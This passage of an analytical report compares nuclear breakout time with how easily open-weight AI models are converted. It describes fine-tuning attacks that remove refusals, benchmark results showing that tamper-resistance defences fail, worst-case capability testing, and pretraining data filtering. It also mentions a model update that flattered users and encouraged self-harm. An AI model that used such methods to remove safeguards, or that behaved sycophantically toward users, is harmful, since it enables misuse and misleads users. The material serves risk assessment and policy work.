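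The IAEA verified and monitored Iran's commitments under these arrangements until 8 May 2019. President Trump had withdrawn the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018 and then reimposed sanctions. After May 2019, Iran began to exceed the limits step by step, and it stopped implementing the agreement altogether in February 2021. The table shows how estimates of breakout time changed. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) includes several of these estimates.

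| Date | Estimated breakout time | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, before the deal | 2 to 3 months | White House |
| January 2019 | about 12 months | US Director of National Intelligence |
| June 2020 | 3 to 6 months | Arms Control Association |
| March 2022 | as little as one week | State Department official |
| March 2023 | 10 to 15 days | chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| May 2025 | probably less than one week | Defense Intelligence Agency |

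Iran did most of this conversion openly. The Arms Control Association notes that Iran told the IAEA about its breaches in advance and said it would reverse them if it got sanctions relief. The agreement had given other governments time to respond if Iran rushed to build a bomb. Iran instead shortened that time gradually, from a year to about a week, in steps that were each small enough for other governments to keep negotiating.

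The IAEA estimated that, just before the June 2025 war, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Enriching uranium to that level takes about 98 percent of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade. According to Scientific American, the agency considered this enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Inspectors still had access to the enrichment plants and visited Fordow on 10 June, but even if they had detected further enrichment immediately, other governments would have had only days to respond.

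#### After the strikes

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The attacks badly damaged the three known enrichment plants. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety, and Iran suspended cooperation. In September, for the first time in more than 15 years, the Institute for Science and International Security (2025), an American research group, published no breakout estimate. It said an estimate would require speculating about which centrifuges had survived and whether Iran could still reach its uranium.

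The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. In June, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reported that the agency could not give the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, told senators that Iran was "a small number of weeks" from weapons-grade material, according to JNS's *Iran 'frighteningly close' to weapons-grade uranium, US energy secretary says*. That could be true if Iran can recover the uranium and has enough working centrifuges, but inspectors can confirm neither. The strikes probably lengthened breakout time, but they also removed most of the outside world's means of estimating it.

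Little had changed by November 2026. Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Bushehr was the only site inspectors had visited since the June 2025 war. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared the day before the first attacks. Inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the bombing began, and the agency still does not know exactly where it is.

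### Criticisms of breakout time

The one-year figure covered only Iran's declared plants. Before the deal, FPRI objected that inspectors might not be able to rule out a hidden stock of centrifuges, and American intelligence agencies thought Iran would more likely use secret facilities than known ones. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* argues that the inspection rules addressed this danger. Because monitors were watching ore and centrifuge parts, a secret plant would also have needed a secret supply chain.

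Inspectors could also request access to undeclared sites. If Iran objected, the agreement allowed 14 days for talks, seven for a commission of the parties and three for Iran to comply. This 24-day delay is short compared with a year, and probably too short to dismantle a large enrichment plant without leaving traces, but it might be long enough to clear out a small workshop. The supply-chain argument was convincing while monitoring lasted. Inspectors lost access to centrifuge workshops in February 2021, and Iran removed the remaining cameras and other JCPOA monitoring equipment in June 2022. The IAEA has said it cannot restore the missing record of how many centrifuges Iran made.

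Breakout time also leaves out building the weapon. Iran would have to turn the gas into metal, shape a core, assemble it with explosives and fit the result to a missile. Former American officials have estimated that this would take about a year. The Arms Control Association thought that before June 2025 Iran could probably have built warheads within six months. A breakout time of one week therefore makes the danger sound more immediate than it is, especially because a country would hardly risk war for a single untested bomb. The negotiators still had good reason to measure enrichment, because it needs large plants that inspectors can watch. The later work is easier to hide, so a government that waits for evidence of weapon assembly may learn of it too late.

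Critics also objected that the limits expired. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) pointed out that Iran could expand centrifuge manufacturing after year eight and install more advanced machines in years 11 to 13, with apparently no restriction on deploying two advanced types after that. Supporters replied that total enrichment capacity would stay level through year 13, that the caps on stockpile and enrichment level lasted until year 15, and that some monitoring continued longer. The critics were right that the agreement only postponed the problem. But after the American withdrawal and Iran's breaches, breakout time fell to about a week almost four years before the first main limits were due to expire in January 2026.

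Knowledge was the hardest thing to limit. Iran could put advanced centrifuges back into storage, but its engineers would still know how to build and run them. State Department officials estimated that breakout time would be less than a year if Iran returned to its obligations under the JCPOA, even though the numerical limits would be the same as before. *Coming Up Short*, a blog post by strategicsimplicity, estimates four to five months if Iran quickly installs machines about six times as productive as the IR-1. To restore the original year of warning, negotiators would have needed tighter limits than those of 2015. The proposal to set a breakout time for AI has a similar difficulty, because better training methods could shorten the time while every agreed limit stayed the same.

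## Open-weight models: how much it takes to undo their safeguards

Even when its breakout time was shortest, Iran needed thousands of centrifuges to finish enriching its uranium, but a person who has downloaded an open-weight model already has nearly everything needed to convert it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that training on a few dozen examples undoes even protections designed to resist tampering within minutes.

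Giving a model a dangerous ability it never had takes far more than making it stop refusing. In 2025, OpenAI tried to add such abilities to one of its own models and made some progress in biology but almost none in hacking.

### Why trained refusals are shallow

Developers train a language model in two main phases. In the first, called pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and acquires most of its knowledge. In the second, developers use far fewer examples to teach it how to behave, including which requests to refuse. The second phase changes how the model responds to a dangerous question but leaves most of the knowledge needed to answer it in place. Undoing the safeguards therefore only requires weakening the behavior learned in the second phase, much as restoring a converted B-52 mostly means reconnecting wires that are still in the aircraft.

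The habit of refusing also involves very little of the model. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a statement by the American AI company Thinking Machines, cites studies in which refusals depended mainly on the first few words of an answer and on a single pattern in the model's internal activity. Researchers could discover this only because they had open weights to study.

Some developers have tried unlearning, which aims to erase dangerous knowledge from a model after pretraining. Tse and colleagues report that these methods tend to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated some of the best of them. Keeping the knowledge out of the training data works better, at least in biology. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models. A developer of a stronger model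 therefore relies more on refusals that are no harder to remove.

### Filters and copies outside the developer's control

Several developers have published filters alongside their models' weights. But whoever runs the model can choose not to run the filter, so disabling it requires no training or skill. The UK AI Security Institute still thinks such filters are useful, because they prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated misuse and give honest companies something to build into their products. The filters are of little use to a verifier, who can't see whether one is running on somebody else's computer.

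The developer also can no longer correct a mistake for all users at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then replaced it with the previous version for everyone. That August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts the two cases. If gpt-oss-120b had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a better version, but each user would have had to choose to install it.

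Nobody knows how many copies of open-weight models exist. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracked about 1,500 open models and found over 3 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026. However, one user may download the same file many times, and anyone who has the file can make any number of copies that no website records.

Engineers can put a hidden watermark in a model to help identify models derived from it. Watermarks resemble the tags that the Office of Technology Assessment considered for cruise missiles, but they are less reliable. *Open Technical Problems* reports that ordinary changes such as fine-tuning or compression can make current watermarks undetectable. Researchers can also infer which model another was derived from by comparing their weights, but mapping all of Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons. Like missile tags, both methods work only on copies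 that someone presents for inspection.

#### Published models without safeguards

Many people publish the models they convert, so these can be roughly counted. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The 11,598 models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 180 million in all, and Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5 percent of them as violating its content policy. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper, a safeguards researcher at MIT, gave a lower count of about 7,000, based on a simple keyword search in late 2025.

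10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the most recent count, covers January 2024 to early March 2026. It found 12,360 Hugging Face pages associated with removing safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held original converted models and 8,164 held compressed copies of them, which are easier to run on a home computer. Most of the rest held blends of several models. Some pages hold the same weights, so the number of distinct models is smaller.

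Converting models also seems to be getting easier. Until October 2025, people published about 89 original converted models a month. Over the next four and a half months, they published about 338 a month, an increase 10a Labs attributes to automation that removed most of the need for skill.

The compressed copies also keep a model available after Hugging Face deletes the original, because they remain under other accounts and on other websites. Three accounts produced 52 percent of these copies. One of the three, with 936 copies, has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data. Closing such accounts might well slow the supply of new copies, but they are a weaker choke point than the one inspectors watched at Votkinsk, because a new account can start making copies the same day.

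### What TamperBench measured

Counts of converted models show that conversion is common, but not how well it works or whether any defence makes it harder. These questions had no clear answer for years because each research group tested its own defence in its own way. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tests on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. The models had up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026.

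The researchers used nine kinds of tampering. Two imitated fine-tuning by someone with no bad intentions, six trained the model on harmful material, and one changed its internal activity while it ran. For each model, they searched for the most damaging version of each kind of tampering. This was sensible because a real attacker can also keep trying until something works.

The researchers used two measures. StrongREJECT rates a model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answers are. MMLU-Pro is a difficult general exam on which guessing would score about 10 percent, since most questions have ten possible answers. The researchers counted only tampering that reduced a model's exam score by no more than a tenth, because the results could otherwise be misleading. Unrestricted tampering made one 8-billion-parameter model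 very compliant, for example, but its exam score fell from 59 to 18 percent, and a model that damaged is probably not much help to a criminal.

Every one of the 21 models reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The most effective kind of tampering produced an average score of 0.84 across the models, and the other five kinds that used harmful training averaged 0.76 to 0.82, so an attacker doesn't need to know which is best. Even the well-meant fine-tuning raised the scores. In a smaller set of tests, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to convert as the small ones, and the 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.93.

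Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven published defences and applied each to three models. The table combines these results with their tests of two defended models that the original researchers had released. Unless otherwise noted, the scores are averages over the malicious kinds of tampering.

| Defence | StrongREJECT score after tampering | Side effects and limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) | 0.85, worst case 0.88 | exam score about 0.45 |
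| TAR, as released | worst case about 0.76 | exam score falls to about 0.18 |
| TAR, rebuilt | 0.79 | no effect on the two other models |
| CTRL and T-Vaccine | 0.70 or more | exam scores on the Llama models fall to 0.07–0.09, about the level of guessing |
| CRL, as released | 0.85, worst case 0.87 | exam score intact; helps a little against accidental damage |
| Booster, RSN-Tune and SDD | within 0.04 of the undefended model | almost no protection |

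TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering, reduced the scores most clearly, but it also cut the released model's exam score by more than half, so no developer would want to publish that model. CTRL and T-Vaccine damaged their models even more. The defences that kept a model useful barely changed how easy it was to convert.

Defences did somewhat better against a much weaker attack. With careful tuning, Booster cut one model's score under weak tampering from 0.56 to 0.07, but another's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, no tuned defence kept the score below 0.82. A good defence may therefore stop a careless user or a half-hearted attacker, but these are not the people the parties to a treaty would worry about most.

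StrongREJECT is limited as evidence of danger because it scores answers on how specific and convincing they are, and a wrong answer can be both. TamperBench therefore shows that anyone can remove these models' refusals, but not how much harm a converted model could help cause, which depends on what the model knows and can do.

### Claims of resistance and what later tests found

Papers that introduce a defence often claim that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. *Open Technical Problems* compared these claims with tests by other research groups and found that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, each of which adjusts the weights once. In his talk, Casper said defences usually last a few dozen steps, or a couple of hundred at best. The defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

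The gap probably exists because the designers of a defence test it against the attacks they had in mind, while outsiders look for others. The designers' claims may be accurate for the original tests and still not predict what an attacker can do.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes models that learn during pretraining to reflect on the safety of what they write. In its tests, harmful fine-tuning pushed the rate of unsafe answers above 75 percent in the comparison models, while the new model's rate stayed low. Building the habit in earlier is reasonable, given how shallow late training is. But the designers ran these tests themselves, and earlier defences also did well in their own designers' tests.

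Even a real improvement in safeguards might not delay conversion for long. *Open Technical Problems* points out that an attack lasting thousands of steps may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. It leaves open whether collecting suitable training material would be a greater obstacle. A defence would have to last many thousands of times longer to make conversion take months, as it would have with Iran's centrifuges in 2016. For now, conversion is far too fast for any inspection schedule, and a verifier would usually have no place to inspect.

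### Worst-case testing: the gpt-oss study

If nobody can prevent or detect the conversion, a developer can still find out beforehand what the converted model could do. Worst-case testing rates every copy of a model by the most dangerous version that testers can produce, a little like SALT II's type rule. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest published example. It describes how OpenAI researchers tested gpt-oss-120b before its release.

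They assumed a strong attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who couldn't build an equivalent model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's best training methods, which few real attackers would have had at the time.

#### Removing refusals

The team first trained the model to stop refusing, which took only mild adjustment. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities stayed about the same.

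One of the biology tests shows how much ability a refusal can hide. It consists of long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, on which human experts score about 20 percent. The version that OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the converted version scored higher than the experts. An inspector who tested only the version planned for release would have recorded no ability in the area where the converted version did best.

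#### Adding capability

The team then tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking by training it further and giving it access to outside tools. Its biology scores rose substantially, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to web browsing and to the model no longer refusing requests, so the specialised training seems to have added fairly little. The model still fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the team had prepared extra training material to address this weakness.

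The team barely improved the model's hacking ability. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. After training, its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless the testers gave it hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early, and training on hacking puzzles didn't fix them. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker could perhaps make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but could hardly do so while trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

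The table compares the costs. Its first row combines estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and *Open Technical Problems*, and the other rows come from the gpt-oss study.

| Conversion | What it takes | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | minutes, dozens of examples, perhaps tens of dollars for a small model | nearly everything the model already knows |
| Adding a dangerous capability | an expert team, specialised data and a budget of a million dollars or more | some improvement in biology, almost none in hacking |
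| Building an equivalent model from scratch | more than the assumed attacker could manage | a model with no safeguards to remove |

A limit on open-weight models should therefore depend mostly on what a model can do without its refusals, because almost anyone can remove them. It is harder for an attacker to make the model more capable, though connecting it to tools can help without changing its weights.

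#### The comparison and the decision

Under OpenAI's internal safety rules, a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below this level, so it compared the converted gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals. The converted gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. In separate tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two models scored about the same.

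The team also compared the converted gpt-oss with three open models that were already available: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It was generally the best of the four in biology, but often only by a little. On most of the tests, another open model matched or nearly matched the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the converted version didn't reach "High" in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI published the weights, and the team accepted that this might add a small amount of new biological capability.

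The team didn't convert the three rival models it compared with gpt-oss. Those models would probably have scored higher if converted, so gpt-oss probably added even less risk than the scores suggest.

The study's other limits led it to understate the absolute danger. The training dataset was fairly small, the tools were basic, and the team didn't restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training the model. Some margins of error were also several points wide. A more persistent attacker might have got further, and one using the methods of late 2026 almost certainly would. The worst case for a model rises as training methods improve, whereas the number of warheads a missile can carry is physically limited.

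The hacking results are also out of date as a guide to what models can do. Thinking Machines notes that Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working attacks without human guidance. Mythos Preview is closed, but an open model with similar skills would be dangerous as soon as someone removed its refusals, even without million-dollar training.

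### Which later releases reported such tests

The gpt-oss study set an example that few developers followed at first. *Open Technical Problems* examined the documentation of ten popular model families released between January and October 2025, each the most downloaded from its developer. Only the gpt-oss documents mentioned a tampering test. (Some of the other developers may have run one without reporting it.)

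Thinking Machines did report such a test for its models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It trained versions of both to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on biological, chemical and other weapons and on hacking. These versions gave no help beyond what existing open models could offer. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release, including FAR.AI, which looked specifically for dangerous weapons and hacking capabilities. Thinking Machines says that refusal "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" in an open release. Its test was narrower than OpenAI's because it measured only what a model could do after someone removed its refusals, whereas OpenAI also tried to add capability. Removing refusals is the cheaper conversion, and many more people can carry it out.

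Other releases have relied on different evidence. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tested a programming model's knowledge of biology and chemistry and its ability to design experiments, and judged that an open release was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501 billion parameters that refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests. That figure is useful to a company choosing a model for its customers, but it applies to the model as released, and the TamperBench results give little reason to expect such a rate to survive tampering.

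Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested it first, then a wider group got access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Releasing in stages gives a developer time to change its mind before the weights are public, but it doesn't make them harder to convert.

### Whether one more model adds much risk

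OpenAI and Thinking Machines both justified their releases partly by what was already available. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, publishing another gives them almost nothing, while researchers and businesses benefit from it. The converted Trident tubes mattered fairly little for a similar reason. Thinking Machines added that defenders already have to cope with open models at least as strong as Inkling. Beyond overall capability, it also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful uses easier.

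This argument is fairly convincing for a single release, provided the developer has compared the model with the alternatives. Tse and colleagues say that most current evaluations still don't do this systematically.

The argument is much weaker as a standing rule, because each release raises the standard against which developers judge the next one. Suppose models become seriously dangerous at 60 points on some test, the best open model scores 40, and developers consider an increase of three points negligible. After seven such releases the best open model scores 61, though no single release looked like a significant step. Two competing developers could do this by taking turns, each pointing to the other's latest model. Wallace and colleagues warn about this in their own study and advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well as the increase. Tse and colleagues recommend regular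 reviews of the cumulative trend.

Such a rule also gives the least cautious developer too much influence. Once one company publishes a dangerous model, every other company can say that its own equally dangerous model adds no further danger. If an arms treaty worked this way, each violation by one party would raise the limit for everyone.

A fixed threshold for worst-case capability, such as OpenAI's "High" level, would avoid the drift. Open models had already come close to expert performance by August 2025, which suggests that such thresholds matter. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and that the best models were within five points of the estimate for human experts. OpenAI had also begun treating its closed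 product ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology by then.

A fixed threshold still has to allow for better future attacks. A model may pass a worst-case test at its release and fail the same test a year later, when attackers have better training methods and tools. If its weights are open, anyone who has already downloaded them can apply the new methods.

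## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data

Worst-case testing measures how dangerous a converted model would be, but a developer can also make the conversion harder by leaving dangerous text out of the pretraining data. The finished model then contains little dangerous knowledge, so an attacker gains little by removing its refusals. The attacker also has to train the model on the missing subject, which takes suitable text and more computing power.

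Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data works only if the missing text is hard to get, and that text is often published science. SALT II's ban on the third stage that the SS-20 missile lacked likewise depended on the stage being hard to get.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

In *Deep Ignorance* (2026), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological threats. They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens (words and fragments of words).

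The team built a two-stage data filter. A program searched every document for terms that a language model had compiled from papers related to biological threats. About 92 percent of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. A small AI model then classified the rest by their content. For example, it could keep a notice asking people to cover their coughs so as not to spread pathogens, and remove instructions for making a pathogen. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

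The team measured the effect with a public test called WMDP-Bio. EleutherAI, the research group where O'Brien led the project, describes it as about 1,200 multiple-choice questions. They cover knowledge that a person would need before attempting a biological attack but that is not dangerous in itself. The unfiltered model got about half of them right, while guessing would get a quarter right. Models can sometimes pick the right option from its wording alone, so the team also asked questions without showing the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on these. Their scores on general tests outside biology did not appear to drop.

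The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training could withstand. One of those defences, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden topic comes up. It worked about as well as filtering before any tampering, but soon failed even under fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text, which did not improve the filtered models' scores. Circuit breaking hides knowledge that is still in the weights, so any change to the weights may expose it.

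Ten thousand steps is still a small obstacle. Three hundred million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the model's training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such fine-tuning run would cost about $50 and take about ten hours on a single advanced chip, if the attacker already had the text.

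O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining the text to be the harder part, because the WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise. This is reasonable, but nobody has measured how good the text has to be. The first attacker to collect the material could also share it. For the timing condition, filtering may add months of collecting, but this probably looks like ordinary scientific reading from outside, and the retraining still takes hours.

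### Information supplied with the question

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if somebody puts it in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone with the right scientific abstract. The models trained on filtered data did well when given the abstract. A search tool could supply such passages automatically, so filtering protects least where the dangerous information is easy to find.

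Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts the model's handling of the topic, wherever the information comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when the abstract was in the prompt. However, no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract, as an attacker can with an open-weight model.

### What filtering costs ordinary biology

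Filters remove some harmless documents and miss some dangerous ones. O'Brien and colleagues compared the word list alone with the full two-stage filter on text for the last part of training, which gives extra weight to high-quality and specialised text. The list alone removed 9.4 percent of the documents and the full filter removed 5 percent, so nearly half of the documents with suspicious words were apparently harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names filtering errors, high costs and damage to data quality as the main difficulties.

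Removing individual tokens (words or parts of words) instead of whole documents can preserve more of a model's useful knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this on medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their filter classified each token in context, because a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. For the same loss of medical ability, this method reduced ability in biology less than removing whole documents did. Their largest model scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, slightly below normal in biology, and at normal levels in other subjects. The filter disagreed with the reference labels on about 11 percent of tokens, and in their experiments even small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective.

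Better labels don't help when the same knowledge serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. A virologist who develops vaccines needs much of what an attacker would want to know. In 2025 Anthropic tested a filter that removed harmful knowledge from a medium-sized model's training data. The model's score on a test of harmful capabilities fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing would give 25. This removed a third of its advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on general tests. But a member of Anthropic's safeguards staff later said that narrow filters had fairly small effects on models' knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. Stronger filters would probably have had to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models became far less useful to scientists.

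O'Brien finds Anthropic's published result encouraging but hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI, and wants more open research. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as success, since a filter that lowers a small model's exam score to near chance can still leave a much stronger model, with tools, able to help an expert.

### Larger models and the price of retraining

Several experiments in 2026 examined how well filtering works as models grow. In one, Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the filtered model matched an ordinary model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models.

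These factors describe how far the filtered model falls behind, but an attacker can close that gap with much less training than a new model would need. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how much medical text a filtered model had to be trained on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered one. When whole documents had been removed, a model with 113 million parameters needed about 0.13 million tokens, and one with a billion needed about 0.10 million. Larger models therefore needed no more text to catch up, even though filtering had left them further behind.

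Glarou and Jaggi also tried a stronger method. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. The table gives their results for models with about a billion parameters.

| Method | Medical text needed to undo it | Relative to removing documents |
|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.10 million tokens | 1 |
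| Removing documents, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million tokens | 1.5 |
| Removing single tokens | 0.23 million tokens | 2.2 |
| Removing documents and suppressing medicine during training | 2.09 million tokens | 20 |

A twentyfold improvement is large for this field, and the advantage grew with model size. In absolute terms, the amount of text the attacker had to train the model on rose from roughly one book to about twenty. The suppressed model stayed worse at answering medical questions for longer than at predicting medical text. That is one reason not to compare these figures directly with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which measured exam answers. Suppression also made the model somewhat worse at biology than filtering alone did.

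Filtering matters most immediately for specialised biological models, many of which are open-weight. Wei, Siegel and Henderson note in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that developers rely on it to prevent misuse of models such as Evo 2, which was trained on DNA sequences. Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering by leaving viral proteins out of the training data for protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins but stayed about as good at others, and the effect was larger in larger models.

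Retraining restored almost all of the lost performance. It cost about $1 for a model with 150 million parameters and between $47 and $79 for one with 3 billion. Those figures exclude the cost of finding the data, most of which is public. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the price could become a real obstacle for much larger models. But even 1,000 times the highest figure would be about $80,000, less than a tenth of the budget that OpenAI assumed for an attack on gpt-oss.

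All of these models are small compared with Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, about 140 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples the filter misses. It might also infer the missing facts from harmless ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as open questions how much filtering larger models need and whether they can learn dangerous things from harmless data.

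### Removable modules

A data filter produces one model with one set of gaps, and a developer that wants a fuller version for vetted scientists has to train another. The firm AE Studio and Anthropic developed a method called GRAM to avoid this. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added a small module to every layer of the model for each sensitive field. Ordinary text trains the shared part of the model. Text on virology always trains the virology module, and in the main experiment it trained the shared part only about half the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module, which the developer can delete before publishing the weights. (*Beyond Data Filtering*, from 2025, describes an earlier method of this kind for removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia.)

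The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. Each module can be on or off, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model. Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering did, with little effect on the model's other knowledge. The researchers compared five of these versions with five separately filtered models, which took five times as much computing to train. When they tried to restore a deleted subject with about half a million tokens of text, this was about as hard with GRAM as with filtering, and much harder than with unlearning. They expect a larger attempt to succeed at least partly.

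GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training text had no labels. An ordinary filter lets unlabelled virology papers through, and the whole model learns from them. With GRAM, the virology module seems to absorb much of the information in these papers because it already specialises in the subject. After deletion, the GRAM model was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model after 60 percent of its training, compared with 85 percent for the filtered model. The GRAM model therefore kept substantial ability, but much of a small model's progress on any subject comes from learning general language.

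The gap between having a module and lacking it widened with model size up to 5 billion parameters, the largest tested. Larger models also appeared to resist retraining better, but the researchers retrained every model on the same amount of text, which made the attack weaker on the larger ones. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary. The company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic mentioned modular training as a possible way to make them safer and argued that testing before release should determine how risky a model is.

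For a treaty between governments, GRAM has a drawback that filtering lacks. A developer that deletes the virology module from the public version presumably keeps a copy, and can restore the full model almost at once. Even replacing the gas generators missing from the converted submarine tubes would take longer. Modular training may therefore make conversion harder for people who download a model but very easy for the developer.

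### Why programming is harder to leave out

Filtering works best when a dangerous ability depends on particular facts. Thinking Machines argues that much biological knowledge is of this kind, because a model learns laboratory conditions, materials and results from specific documents and can't easily work them out. If those documents are a small part of the training data, removing them does little harm to the model's other abilities. Thinking Machines presents this as a hypothesis, and concedes that a model with good general reasoning might work out the missing facts.

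Hacking depends more on skills that the developer wants to keep. A model that can find and repair a flaw in a program has most of the skills needed to exploit one, and it learns them from ordinary code. General weaknesses held gpt-oss back, and no set of documents about hacking would fix those. Later models have improved in these areas because developers made them better at long tasks of every kind. A filter could remove descriptions of particular attacks, but one strong enough to prevent hacking would probably have to remove much of the programming material too.

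GRAM's cybersecurity results do not contradict this. The module learned from research papers, and the test measured how well the model predicted similar papers, not whether it could break into a computer. Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from useful ones when they overlap heavily.

Filtering is also unreliable against general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to corrupt than others. They suspect this is because such tendencies, unlike scientific facts, don't depend on precise knowledge that a filter could withhold.

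### Verifying that a capability is absent

To check a developer's claim, an outsider could start with the training data, but developers usually disclose little about it. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found almost nothing of interest in the data documentation for the model of that name, which says mainly that the text came from the public internet and other parties. O'Brien and colleagues published their training data, filtering code and models, so anyone can search the text for what the filter missed. A suspicious government would also need evidence that the developer trained the model on that text and nothing else. Repeating the whole training run to find out would be very expensive for a large model.

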